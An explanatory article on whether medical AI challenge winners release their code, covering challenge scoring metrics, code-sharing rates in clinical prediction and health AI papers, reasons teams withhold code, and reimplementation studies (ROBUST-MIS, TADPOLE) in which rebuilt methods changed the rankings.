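# Medical AI challenge winners without public code: reproducibility and its effect on benchmarking

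## How medical AI challenges work and what reproducing an entry requires

A medical AI challenge is an open competition in which teams solve the same task on the same clinical data and the organisers rank them. The task may be to outline a tumour on a scan, to find an abnormal rhythm in a heart recording, or to predict from routine measurements which patients will deteriorate. Before medical imaging had challenges, each group tested its method on its own data. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, a 2018 analysis of the field, explains that this made fair comparison impossible. In *BIAS*, a guideline for reporting challenges, Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues (2019) count 150 challenges with 549 tasks over twelve years, and compare their role to that of clinical trials for new drugs.

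A challenge rank shows only that a method did well once, on one test set, but researchers typically treat the winning method as the new state of the art, as Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023) observe in *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*. A researcher who later develops a new method needs a working copy of the winner as a baseline, so that the two can be compared on the same patients. If the winning team never released its source code, the researcher has to rebuild the method, leave it out, or copy its old score from the published ranking and hope that the conditions match.

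### One entry, from data release to overview paper

MAMA-MIA, a breast MRI challenge held with the 2025 MICCAI conference, followed the usual course. Its main task was to outline the primary tumour. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 teams reached the final phase and that MIC, a team from the German Cancer Research Center, won the main task.

The organisers first released training scans from 1,506 patients at 25 American institutions, with tumour outlines that a panel of 16 clinicians had checked and, where necessary, corrected. They withheld data from 574 patients in Poland, Lithuania and Spain, using 58 cases for trial runs and 516 as the hidden test set. Teams cannot see the correct answers for a hidden test set, and in this challenge they could not see the scans either.

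MIC then built its method from nnU-Net, a public segmentation framework that most teams in such challenges use. It pretrained a large version of nnU-Net on 4,799 public MRI volumes by masking parts of each scan and having the network fill them in. It then trained the network on the challenge's own cases, using three images per patient, one taken before the injection of contrast agent and two after. The final entry combined five such networks and used a box around the breast to clean up their output. Each step involved choices, and the organisers never see most of the options a team tries. *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) surveyed participants in 2021 challenges and found that the median respondent had spent 80 working hours on method development. Training the final model took a median of 24 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 267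 hours for all the models trained, including failures.

Teams could make up to 15 trial submissions on the 58 validation cases, one a day, and then one final submission. They submitted an archive with source code and model weights, the numbers that a network has learned in training, and a public platform ran it on the hidden scans. In other challenges, teams submit either their predictions alone or a container, a package that holds a program and the software it needs. The platform scored the output, and the organisers published the leaderboard. The overview paper, which came later, describes each leading method in a paragraph and a table column and, in this case, links to the code repositories of the top five teams, including MIC.

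### How outputs become a rank

Most segmentation challenges score entries with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted region P and a reference region G:

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

Suppose a radiologist marks 100 volume elements as tumour, an algorithm marks 80, and 60 of them coincide. The Dice score is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 0.67. No overlap gives 0 and identical regions give 1. Human experts do not reach 1 against each other either. In the TriALS challenge on liver lesions in CT, two radiologists independently outlined the same 16 contrast-enhanced scans, and the mean Dice score between them was 0.742 (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026, *TriALS*). They either agreed almost perfectly or disagreed about whether there was a lesion at all.

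MIC's mean Dice on the hidden MAMA-MIA cases was 0.736, against 0.687 for the organisers' baseline, a plain nnU-Net. To rank entries, the organisers averaged Dice with a measure of how far the predicted outline strays from the true one, which gave MIC a performance score of 0.819. They then averaged that with a fairness score, which is higher when accuracy is similar across age groups, menopausal status and breast density. MIC's fairness score was 0.953, and its final score of 0.886 put it first, ahead of a team with 0.882.

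The choice of formula mattered far more in the challenge's other task, which was to predict from the scan taken before chemotherapy whether the tumour would disappear under treatment. A common measure for such yes-or-no predictions is the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two responders score 0.8 and 0.4 and two non-responders score 0.5 and 0.3, the responder scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The winner of this task had an AUC of 0.456, no better than guessing, and identified about 1% of the patients who responded, so it was not the state of the art in predicting treatment response. It won because its performance was similar across subgroups and the AUC did not count towards the ranking. Garrucho and colleagues show that the team in 13th place would have come first if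 fairness had been removed from the score.

Researchers use Kendall's tau to measure how closely two rankings agree. They count the pairs of teams that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs in opposite order, and divide by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four teams make six pairs, so if two rankings differ only in the order of the first and second teams, five pairs agree and one does not, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Two rankings can have different winners even when tau seems to show fair agreement. Reinke and colleagues obtained a tau of 0.59 for two rankings of seven teams in which the winner and the runner-up had changed places.

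The strength of the evidence from one win depends on the size of the lead and of the test set. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined the segmentation papers from one large conference. The typical claimed improvement was 0.01 Dice, and the median test set held 62 images. They estimated that the probability of a false claim of superiority exceeded 5% in 53% of the papers, and that supporting a claimed gain of 0.01 requires a test set about ten times larger. Good challenges provide stronger evidence. MIC led the next-best team by 0.018 Dice on 516 patients. In TriALS, which a team of the same name also won, Elbatel and colleagues redrew the test cases at random 1,000 times, and that team came first every time on contrast-enhanced scans at all three hospitals. Such a lead is unlikely to be luck, but it was measured only on those hospitals'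 patients and under that scoring rule.

### What an entry leaves behind

After the challenge closes, an outsider may want to check the score, run the method on new patients, retrain it on other data, or find out which components made it perform well. Which of these they can do depends on what the team and the organisers release. Releases can include inference code, which applies a trained model to new cases, and training code, which produces the model from the training data.

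| Released artefact | Check the score | Run on new patients | Retrain | Find the component that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions on the test cases | Yes, given the correct answers | No | No | No |
| Method description | No | Only after reimplementation | Only after reimplementation | It suggests candidates; testing them takes a reimplementation |
| Container (inference only) | Yes, given the test cases and answers | Yes, if the data have the expected format | No | Hardly |
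| Model weights alone | No | No, until someone supplies matching inference code | Further training is possible once the architecture is known | No |
| Inference code with weights | Yes, given the test cases and answers | Yes | Further training is possible, but not a repeat of the original training | Only steps after training, such as combining several networks |
| Training code with training data | Approximately, by training a new model and scoring it | Yes, after training | Yes | Yes, by removing one part at a time and retraining |

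No matter what a team releases, checking its score requires the organisers' cooperation, because the organisers hold the test answers. Some organisers cooperate after the challenge ends. *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC* (2026) reports that the organisers of IUGC, a challenge on ultrasound during labour, released encrypted test answers with a scoring tool. Later researchers can use these to evaluate new methods as often as they like.

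The requirement in the last column of the table is the hardest to meet. Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues note that it typically remains unknown which feature of an algorithm makes it better than its competitors. Many researchers suspect that how a team varies its training images often matters more than the network design it advertises. Published code lets others test such explanations, but they still have to run the experiments. In MAMA-MIA's treatment-response task, the team FME, which released its code, achieved the highest AUC with a mixture of pretrained networks, a large ensemble and altered copies of each test scan. Garrucho and colleagues write that the contributions of these components "cannot be disentangled" from the results. To separate them, someone would have to use FME's training code to retrain the system without each component in turn.

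For simple clinical prediction models, the table reduces almost to a single row. A logistic regression is an equation with a handful of coefficients, so printing the full equation releases the method description, inference code and weights together. Even so, *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension*, a review of 17 such studies, found only four that gave enough information to calculate a patient's risk. The machine-learning models fared worst because most came without code or a trained model, and millions of weights cannot be printed in a journal.

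A ranking can be fair even when the code behind it is not public. REG2025, a challenge on writing pathology reports from tissue images, required its five best teams to submit their source code and paid prizes only after the organisers had verified that the results were reproducible. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) reports that the organisers used the code only for this check and did not publish it. Readers therefore have good reason to trust the ranking, although the process did not give them a program they could run on another hospital's slides.

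### Three kinds of reproducibility

"Reproducible" covers several requirements. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three of them, and later writers on medical AI have largely kept this division.

Technical reproducibility means that the same code on the same data gives the same numbers. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2022) calls this "exact" reproducibility. Besides the code, it requires the division of the data into training and test cases, the rule for choosing the final model, the random seeds, the software versions and even the model of graphics processor. McDermott and colleagues warn that released code may also fail to run or lack critical details. Google's model for detecting breast cancer is the standard clinical example of failure. It had a high-profile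 publication, but its training data were private and its code unavailable, so outsiders could not verify the results. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) describes this situation as common in healthcare AI.

Statistical reproducibility means that the result holds when only chance elements change, such as the random seed or the sample of patients drawn from the same population. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, tested this on models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They trained each model 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The neural networks' overall performance hardly varied and was close to that of logistic regression. But the risk the networks assigned to an individual patient varied about as much as when Miller and Blume replaced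 the training sample, and for patients near a treatment threshold the difference could reverse the recommendation. A retrained challenge winner could therefore match its old leaderboard score and still give different predictions from the original for particular patients. Checking for such differences requires the original weights as well as the training code.

Conceptual reproducibility means that a finding holds in a new setting that the original claim was supposed to cover, typically another hospital. Elbatel and colleagues tested PASTA, a liver lesion model, on the contrast-enhanced TriALS scans. It reached a Dice score of 0.700 on patients from Cairo and 0.513 on patients from a hospital in Guangzhou. The groups were small, at 28 and 25 patients. The challenge winner's score fell only from 0.791 to 0.750 between them, so harder cases alone don't explain PASTA's drop. Elbatel and colleagues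 suspect that the Cairo scans overlapped with the kind of data PASTA was trained on. They could make this comparison because PASTA's developers had released the model's weights.

Researchers disagree about the value of technical reproduction. Some critics consider rerunning identical code on identical data a waste of effort that could at best expose fraud, which is rare. Colliot and colleagues answer that honest errors are common, and that a rerun can reveal a programming mistake or test cases that have leaked into the training data. They agree that conceptual reproduction supports a finding most strongly and in principle requires only a sufficiently detailed paper, but in practice they want the code too. If a method rebuilt from its description performs badly at a new hospital, either the method does not generalize or the rebuilders made a mistake, and without the original code they often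 cannot tell which.

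## How often code is shared, and why teams withhold it

Developers of medical prediction models usually don't release their original code. The largest count comes from a review of about 4,000 clinical prediction studies, published in *Nature Medicine* in autumn 2026. According to OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026), a press release from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, only 12% of the studies shared code, and even then "it was rarely reproducible". The 12% figure is sound, if anything a little high. The remark about reproducibility should be treated with more caution, because the reviewers did not run any of the code.

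### Clinical prediction studies

The review's preprint, *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026), gives the method and detailed counts. The researchers collected the PubMed articles that cited TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, or its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI. They kept the 3,967 open-access studies that developed, updated or validated a model with several predictors. The language model GPT-5.2 then searched each article for statements about code and links to it. Two reviewers annotated 500 articles by hand as a check, and GPT-5.2's link retrieval was 92.3% accurate.

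By this count, 482 studies (12.2%) shared code. This includes 75 that placed code in an appendix and 27 that linked to a site the download software could not handle. Sounack and colleagues did not verify the code in either group. They obtained source code for the other 380 studies (9.6%). Another 38 links did not lead to code, typically because the repository was private, the address was malformed or the link pointed to a user's profile. Careful authors are overrepresented in the sample because every paper in it cited a reporting checklist, so the rate in the whole prediction literature may well be lower.

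Rates of code sharing varied widely between journals. Of the 71 journals with more than ten articles in the sample, 17 had no article with shared code. *Nature Communications* had code for 10 of 14 articles, *npj Digital Medicine* for 16 of 28, and *PLOS Medicine* and *PLOS Digital Health* for 10 of 19 each. All four give authors guidance on sharing code. The editors of *npj Digital Medicine* also "reserve the right to decline the manuscript if important code is unavailable", yet 12 of its 28 articles had none. Among countries, Finland (33.3%), Belgium (26.7%) and Israel (23.1%) had the highest rates, but the comparison included countries with as few as 11 articles, so the order at the top means little. China supplied almost a third of all the articles.

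Code sharing has slowly become more common, rising from 14.5% in 2024 to 15.8% in the part of 2025 that the review covers. In 2025, 30 of 101 articles that cited only TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 42 of 356 that cited only the older TRIPOD. The newer checklist, unlike the older one, has an item on code, which may explain part of the difference. Authors who cite a checklist for AI models may also come from fields where sharing is already normal.

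The press release uses "reproducible" to refer to a set of 14 features in the preprint that make code easier to rerun. GPT-5.2 read each repository and recorded which of the features were present. The table gives the main results.

| Feature | Share of the 380 repositories | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| README file of any quality | 80.5% | A place to start |
| README that explains purpose and expected outputs | 52.1% | Checking whether a run has worked |
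| Fixed random seeds | 64.3% of the 286 with a random component | Getting the same numbers twice |
| List of required software | 37.6% | Rebuilding the original environment |
| List of required software with version limits | 21.6% | Avoiding errors from later updates |
| Data or a sample dataset | 37.1% | A trial run |
| Licence | 35.3% | Legal permission to reuse the code |
| Hardware requirements | 8.4% | Knowing whether the code will run at all |
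| Automated tests | 3.9% | Finding out what has broken |

These judgements are based on the files in each repository. On 35 repositories that two people had also assessed, the language model agreed perfectly with them about whether a README or a licence existed, but noticeably less well about whether the documentation was adequate. The features also don't determine whether the code runs, since a patient user can get a repository working without most of them, and one that has them all can still fail. Sounack and colleagues cite a harsher test, an earlier attempt to rerun Python notebooks from biomedical articles, in which only 5.3% ran from start to finish. "Rarely reproducible" is therefore probably true, but that rerun is better evidence for it than the file assessments are.

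A paper's text cannot fill all of these gaps. *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code* (Bwiza Gihana Deborah, 2026) quotes Tom Pollard, a senior author on the review, as saying that a methods section "can only capture so much detail".

### Health AI papers at conferences and in journals

Wu and colleagues looked at a broader literature, AI papers in healthcare from 2018 to 2024. Their overview figure shows the 3,039 papers they first identified, but their text and analysis use the 2,610 that remained after they dropped papers with no retrievable full text, no citation data or no research content. Of these, 528 came from three specialist conferences (CHIL, ML4H and MLHC) and 2,082 from PubMed.

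Wu and colleagues detected shared code by searching the main text of each paper, excluding references, for the names of four hosting services: GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo and Colab. The method is simple but crude, since it counts papers that only link to somebody else's software and misses code hosted elsewhere, such as on a university server. To check it, they read 30 papers themselves. The search was right about code in 87% of them, with precision and recall both 0.71. These figures imply that seven of the 30 papers shared code, and that the search found five of these, missed two, and wrongly flagged two others. The errors cancelled out, so the estimated and true rates in the sample were both 23%. That is reassuring about the average, but a sample of 30 is compatible with a true rate across all papers anywhere from about 12% to 41%.

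Their main result is that 74% of the papers used private data or did not share code. The share using private data is probably overstated, because the search recognised only well-known public datasets. In the 30-paper check, the search put public data use at 33% when the true figure was 50%. However, most of the 74% did not share code. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to a code repository, so PubMed papers without a link make up about 64% of the whole sample.

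About 60 to 70% of papers at the specialist conferences used public data, compared with 25% in PubMed, and they shared code significantly more often. Their code-sharing rate also rose over the years, while PubMed's barely changed. But at least 58% of recent papers at MLHC, the least open of the three conferences, still had no code link. Wu and colleagues think stricter requirements may explain the higher rates at CHIL and ML4H. Papers on electronic health records shared code least often, which is unfortunate for clinical prediction because many of its models are built on these records.

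Papers that used public data and shared code received on average 110% more citations than papers that did neither. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) mentions other work in which code sharing was associated with higher citations. These associations don't show that releasing code increases citations. Well-funded groups may both publish more visible work and have staff to prepare code for release, and a paper at a specialist conference may attract more citations regardless of what it releases. The 110% figure also combines the effect of sharing code with that of using public data. For code alone, Wu and colleagues found that citations for papers with and without code overlapped so much that an individual academic might not notice a difference.

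### Challenge winners

One would expect challenge teams to share code more often than the average author, because the organisers have already cleared the training data for outside use, which makes patient privacy less of an obstacle. Many entries also already run on other people's computers. In the 2021 survey of challenge participants, Eisenmann and colleagues report that 72% of the competitions accepted submissions as Docker containers.

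Handing a program to the organisers does not make it public, however, as the REG2025 case showed. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) covers 249 challenges held between 2018 and 2023. In 49% of them teams had to submit an algorithm or code, and in 46% they submitted only results. A third of the challenges had no associated publication, and where a challenge paper did appear, it came a median of 1.6 years after the challenge opened. An outsider may therefore go a long time with neither the program nor a proper description of it.

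In the BIAS guideline, Maier-Hein and colleagues ask organisers to state how accessible the teams' code will be. In the design document for a 2019 challenge on surgical instruments, *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (2020), the organisers promised to publish their own evaluation code, but about the teams' code they wrote only that "participants are encouraged to release their methods in open source".

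Encouraging teams to share code works in some challenges and not in others. *PET Rapid Image Reconstruction Challenge (PETRIC)* (2025) reports that all three top-scoring teams in PETRIC, a challenge on reconstructing PET images quickly, published their code. The five leading MAMA-MIA teams also published theirs. *SMILE-UHURA Challenge* (2024) reports that some teams in a challenge on small brain vessels released no code. These cases are too few to show how often teams share code, particularly since organisers have more reason to write about code when their winners have released it.

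Neither of the two studies of the 2021 challenges, which together covered 80 competitions, reports how many winners released their code, and no such count across challenges has been found. Compiling one for past challenges would not be hard, because the winners' names are public and most repositories are easy to find. For now, the nearest substitutes are the 12% for prediction studies and the figures from Wu and colleagues, both of which describe ordinary papers.

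Eisenmann and colleagues analysed 249 responses from challenge participants, of whom 86% had an academic affiliation and 12% an industrial one, with some overlap. Of these participants, 70% said they took part to exchange knowledge and 65% to compare their method with others. Half wanted a place in the challenge publication, 42% wanted to win, and only 16% cared about prize money. Most also relied on released code themselves, with 57% starting from the code base of an existing baseline method.

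The companion study, *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023), found that 64% of winners had been determined to win, compared with 40% of non-winners. Winners had spent a median of 120 hours on the problem before deciding to submit, compared with 56 hours for non-winners. Wanting to win might make a team more protective of its method, but it might equally make the team keen for everyone to use it, and we can't tell which from the study.

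### Documented and plausible reasons

Neither study reports why winners keep their code closed, so the reasons have to come from less direct evidence. Measured patterns support some of these reasons, but others are only reasonable guesses.

The best-supported explanation is that in many settings nobody requires code and a team loses nothing by withholding it. Sharing is high at journals that ask for code and absent at many others, and Wu and colleagues found substantially higher rates at conferences with a sharing mandate. This is a correlation, and authors who already intend to share may choose those venues. But the explanation fits how challenges work, because where organisers only encourage release, a team can receive its rank, prize and place in the overview paper without publishing its code. Wu and colleagues also say that the pressure to "publish or perish" leads researchers to put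 the next paper ahead of reproducibility, though they did not measure this.

Commercial value keeps some code closed, but it cannot explain most of the missing code. Wu and colleagues list proprietary code among the main obstacles to reproducibility in healthcare AI, citing Google's breast cancer model. In their data, however, industry papers came with code only slightly less often than university papers, and most papers in every group had none. The comparison is imprecise because they counted e-mail addresses ending in .com or .org as industrial, which could include academics using private accounts. Even so, 86% of challenge participants are in academia, so trade secrets would have to be common in universities to explain much of the missing code. Some academic teams hope to found a company or license their method, but it is unknown how many withhold code for that reason.

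Teams may withhold code because cleaning it up takes work, and some indirect evidence supports this. Almost a third of the 2021 participants said that they had not had enough time even to develop their method. Winning entries can also be awkward to package. Among the 38 winners who answered the companion survey, 61% had used a pipeline with several stages and 79% had curated the data, for instance by cleaning the annotations. A full release would have to include those corrections as well as the code. However, about half of all participants estimated that they had edited on the order of a thousand lines of code, and another third on the order of a hundred. Documenting that much code takes days, and a team that has submitted a container already has a version that runs. Putting the training code in order is a larger job, and the organisers may never have asked to see that code.

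Licences and data agreements are well documented as restrictions, but there is less evidence that teams withhold code because of them. The teams in the 2019 instrument challenge agreed to use the images only within the challenge and not to pass them on. Such terms leave unclear whether a team may publish weights trained on the images. Extra training data can add further restrictions, but only 20 of the 233 deep-learning solutions in the 2021 survey used any, and only five of those used private medical data for the same type of task. About a third of the networks started from weights pretrained on another image collection, and the owner of those weights may limit what others do with them. These restrictions can justify withholding weights or data, but they are rarely a reason to withhold code, and Wu and colleagues note that sharing code generally poses no privacy risk.

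Fear of being overtaken is the reason with the least evidence. A winner who publishes everything makes it easier for rivals to win the next edition of the challenge or to publish improvements first. The first concern applies only to challenges that are repeated, and 71% of those held between 2018 and 2023 were new, while just 6% had reached a fifth edition. The second applies more widely. It would lead a team to delay release until its own paper is out, and some of these teams presumably never release the code.

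### Whether to admit closed entries

If teams withhold code mainly because nobody requires it, organisers could require it, as PhysioNet does in its challenges on physiological signals. The argument against a general rule is that it would probably keep out companies that sell segmentation products, because they cannot publish their code without giving away what they sell. The leaderboard would then rank only methods whose owners were willing to publish them, and might omit the best one available. Hospitals would also lose an independent measurement, on a hidden test set, of products for which they may otherwise have only the vendor's figures.

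Researchers can also learn from a winning algorithm whose code is withheld. The organisers of the 2021 competitions judged that 43% of the winning algorithms exceeded the state of the art. If the code for one of these had stayed private, other groups would still have learned from its score that a better result on that task was possible and worth pursuing.

How much a ban on withholding code would harm challenges depends on how many companies would leave, which the surveys cannot settle. Industry made up 12% of participants in 2021, which is a rough upper limit on the share that would leave, since some of these respondents also held academic posts and some firms publish their code anyway. Even a small group of departing teams could include several of the strongest. Wu and colleagues argue that code sharing should be "a straightforward and enforceable requirement" for academic researchers,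 who are not bound by a company's secrets. Organisers could adopt that rule and exempt companies, although they would have to decide how to treat teams with ties to both academia and industry.

An exemption seems reasonable as long as the leaderboard marks closed entries. These entries can keep their rank, but they are poor baselines for later research.

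## Rebuilding a method from its written description

A researcher can reimplement an entry without public code from its written description, but this works only if the description specifies every choice that affects the score. Reinke and colleagues rebuilt all seven methods from one challenge task this way and ranked them by the original rules. Those rules named separate winners for accuracy and robustness, and both winners changed.

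### Seven methods for outlining surgical instruments

The challenge was ROBUST-MIS, a 2019 competition on segmenting surgical instruments whose organisers encouraged but did not require teams to release their code. According to *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019*, the organisers annotated 10,040 images from 30 keyhole operations and released 5,983 of them for training. The 2,880 images used for the final rankings came from a type of operation absent from the training data. In the task that Reinke and colleagues chose, a method must outline every instrument separately, so two crossing instruments count as two objects. The scoring program pairs each predicted instrument with a reference outline, calculates the Dice score for each pair and averages the scores over the image.

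ROBUST-MIS was a favourable case for reimplementation. Along with its program, every team had to submit a document describing its method in enough detail to reproduce it. It had to cover the network architecture, the data augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as rotations) and all hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses itself. Reinke and colleagues considered this an unusually large amount of information for a challenge.

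They worked from these documents and the summaries in the challenge paper, and used each team's programming languages and libraries where they knew them. When a document was ambiguous or left out a detail, they checked the literature it cited, then other literature. As a last resort, they surveyed public code for similar methods and took the most popular approach that worked reasonably well. If two readings seemed equally likely, they trained the method both ways and kept the version that did better on validation data, which may have been one that the original team never used.

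Reinke and colleagues classed each gap as minor or major. A gap was minor if the missing or clearly wrong information probably had little effect, or if they could fill it in confidently from the context. It was major if the missing decision probably had a large effect, or if the context gave them little or no help. They thought their choices for major gaps were highly unlikely to match the original. They found gaps at every step, from preparing the images to producing the final outlines, and could not identify one team's basic network architecture.

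### The rankings before and after

The accuracy ranking is based on how many rivals a method beats in pairwise significance tests over the test images. The robustness ranking uses the 5th percentile of a method's image scores, so it depends on the images where the method performs worst. Reinke and colleagues label the teams A1 to A7.

| Team | Accuracy rank, original | Accuracy rank, rebuilt | Robustness rank (score), original | Robustness rank (score), rebuilt |
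|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 5 (0.17) | 2 (0.11) |
| A2 | 2 | 1 | 2 (0.26) | 1 (0.28) |
| A3 | 3 | 5 | 6 (0.00) | 4 (0.00) |
| A4 | 4 | 3 | 3 (0.22) | 4 (0.00) |
| A5 | 4 | 4 | 1 (0.31) | 3 (0.04) |
| A6 | 6 | 7 | 6 (0.00) | 4 (0.00) |
| A7 | 7 | 6 | 4 (0.19) | 4 (0.00) |

A2 came first in both rebuilt rankings and was the only method whose scores were distributed similarly to the original ones. A5, the original winner for robustness, fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

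Seven teams make 21 pairs. The two accuracy rankings agree on 16 of them and disagree on four: A1 and A2, A3 and A4, A3 and A5, and A6 and A7. The remaining pair, A4 and A5, was tied in the original. When there are ties, the denominator of Kendall's tau is no longer the total number of pairs. It is the square root of the number of untied pairs in one ranking times the number in the other, here 20 and 21:

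tau = (16 − 4) / √(20 × 21) = 12 / 20.49 = 0.59

For robustness, the original and rebuilt rankings put 11 pairs in the same order and four in the opposite order. The other six pairs are ties among the four rebuilt methods that scored zero, and one of those pairs was also tied in the original. Tau is therefore (11 − 4) / √(20 × 15), or 0.40.

The published robustness table lists A1 as falling one place, but its ranks show A1 rising from fifth to second. Based on the ranks, the teams moved by an average of 11/7, or about 1.6 places. Reinke and colleagues report 1.3, the average of the printed changes. The ranks are probably correct, since they reproduce the published tau of 0.40.

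The chance selection of test images does not explain the new accuracy ranking. Reinke and colleagues redrew the test images 1,000 times, and the original accuracy ranking hardly ever changed (mean tau 1.00). The new ranking was almost as stable (0.98). The original robustness ranking was less stable (0.85), probably because it depends on a few bad images.

### Why some choices are harder to recover

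Model selection and data augmentation had the most deficiencies, both major and minor, followed by the data splits and the description of inference on new images. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, had few deficiencies. Few optimisers are in common use, the choice is easy to find in the source code, and almost every team stated it clearly. In the challenge paper's summary of ten teams across all tasks, nine used one of two standard optimisers, and the tenth team's entry is blank.

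A team can name its augmentations in one line, but reproducing them also requires knowing how strong each one is, how often to apply it and in what order. The same summary says one team used a single augmentation, a horizontal flip with a probability of 0.5, which anyone could copy. For another team, fisensee, it lists eight kinds, including rotation, elastic deformation and added noise, without strengths or probabilities.

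If a method uses augmentation, a description that gives only the number of epochs can also mean very different amounts of training. An epoch is normally one pass through the training images. Some teams add altered copies to the dataset before training, so each epoch covers both the originals and the copies. Others alter the images as the program loads them, so an epoch keeps its original length but the images differ each time.

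Training produces a series of slightly different networks, and model selection is the choice of which one to submit. The usual rule is to take the network with the lowest error on validation cases. This worked poorly for the robustness ranking in ROBUST-MIS, because a method that misses the instruments completely in 5% of the images can score zero, however well it does on the rest. Teams were better off submitting a network that outlines too much than one that sometimes finds nothing. Many teams did not describe how they selected their network, or gave only part of what someone rebuilding the method would need. The organisers had not supplied validation cases, so each team split the training data itself, and a different split can lead to a different choice of network.

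Readers could answer most questions about augmentation from published code, because the program has to contain the values. They may not be able to answer questions about model selection, because if someone compared several networks by hand and picked one, the code may contain no trace of the decision. Reinke and colleagues therefore ask teams to document model selection in measurable terms where possible. They also ask teams to explain the reasons for any unusually complicated step, since someone who knows a step's purpose can check whether the rebuilt version achieves it.

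### Missing detail or chance in training

Reinke and colleagues think poor documentation was the main cause of the changed rankings. The number of gaps in the documentation makes this plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effect of missing detail from the effect of randomness in training. Apparently only one of the seven teams reduced this randomness by averaging over several networks.

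The experiment lacks a control in which someone retrains the original code several times and ranks the retrained methods. If those rankings also agreed with the original at a tau of only about 0.6, the descriptions would not be the cause of the disagreement. The control might have been feasible for at least one method, A1. Its scores match those of fisensee in the challenge paper, a team that had members at the German Cancer Research Center, where Reinke and colleagues also work.

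Of the five methods that originally had a robustness score above zero, four did worse when rebuilt and only A2 improved, by 0.02. This is weak evidence that the written descriptions left out details, because chance alone should move scores both ways. However, each team had presumably submitted its best network, and a new training run would tend to fall short of a hand-picked network even with identical code. The rebuilders may also have made mistakes.

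The two tau values come from seven methods in one challenge, so they may not be typical. Reinke and colleagues acknowledge the single challenge and the randomness as limitations, and say their own study might count as non-reproducible. Still, methods from challenges that ask for less documentation are unlikely to be easier to rebuild.

### Rewriting TADPOLE's benchmark methods

Randomness in training cannot explain a changed score if the method involves no training. One such method comes from TADPOLE, a challenge on Alzheimer's disease. *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020) compared 92 algorithms from 33 teams that forecast how 219 people at risk would develop. One target was the diagnosis, which could be normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The organisers scored it with a multiclass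 AUC, the average of the ordinary AUCs for each pair of diagnoses.

The organisers also entered simple benchmark methods. One, called Last Visit, predicts that each person's diagnosis will stay the same as at their latest visit. Another feeds six measurements, including age and the volume of the brain's ventricles, into a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

A follow-up project, TADPOLE-SHARE, collects the code of TADPOLE entries in a common format. Hernández Giménez (2021) ran this code and reported lower scores than the leaderboard showed, in the forum post *TadpoleShare vs TadpoleChallenge results in benchmark methods*. The multiclass AUC was 0.796 for the support vector machine, against 0.836 in the challenge, and 0.741 for Last Visit, against 0.774. Esther Bron replied for the project that its maintainers were getting the same numbers. They had rewritten basically every line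 of the benchmark methods to make the code easier to use, and had then tried to trace the differences without success.

Bron suspected the treatment of missing values, which is plausible for the support vector machine. About 38% of the visits in the training data had no MRI scan, and so no new ventricle volume, so the program has to fill in a value. The TADPOLE (2019) leaderboard page lists many ways teams did this, including using population averages, a person's last known value or zero. But it lists no such step for Last Visit, whose score also fell. Even that program must do something when the latest visit has no recorded diagnosis.

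The support vector machine's balanced accuracy, which depends only on the predicted diagnoses, was almost unchanged at 0.767 against 0.764. AUC also depends on the predicted probabilities. A support vector machine does not produce probabilities by itself, so a difference in how the two programs calculate them could have lowered the AUC without affecting the balanced accuracy. This is a guess, and it would not explain why Last Visit's balanced accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.760. Bron expected no difference in the data, and randomness does not explain the drop because Last Visit only carries the old diagnosis forward.

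A loss of 0.040 is large on this leaderboard. On diagnosis, the support vector machine placed 30th of 58 entries, and a score of 0.796 would have placed it 40th. The winner, Frog, had a multiclass AUC of 0.931, followed by entries with 0.921 and 0.907. If Frog lost 0.040 in a rewrite, it would drop to 11th. The test set had only 219 people, so small gaps between places may be due to chance. But the two versions of each benchmark were supposed to have been tested on the same people, so a lucky or unlucky sample would not explain the difference between them.

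In *An international study on the collection and combination of optimised algorithms*, Mulder (2021) tested five rewritten methods from TADPOLE-SHARE, including three that had competed in the challenge. The scores after rewriting are averages over 100 redrawn test sets, so the scores for the two benchmarks differ slightly from the forum figures.

| Method | Multiclass AUC in the challenge | Multiclass AUC after rewriting |
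|---|---|---|
| EMC-EB | 0.907 | 0.884 |
| EMC1 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| BORREGOTECMTY | 0.866 | 0.889 |
| Support vector machine | 0.836 | 0.792 |
| Last Visit | 0.774 | 0.756 |

EMC-EB fell from first to third, and the other two competing methods moved up. Eight of the ten pairs of methods kept their order and two reversed, which gives a tau of 0.6. With standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03, the changes among the top three could be partly noise. Mulder attributes the changes to the rewriting.

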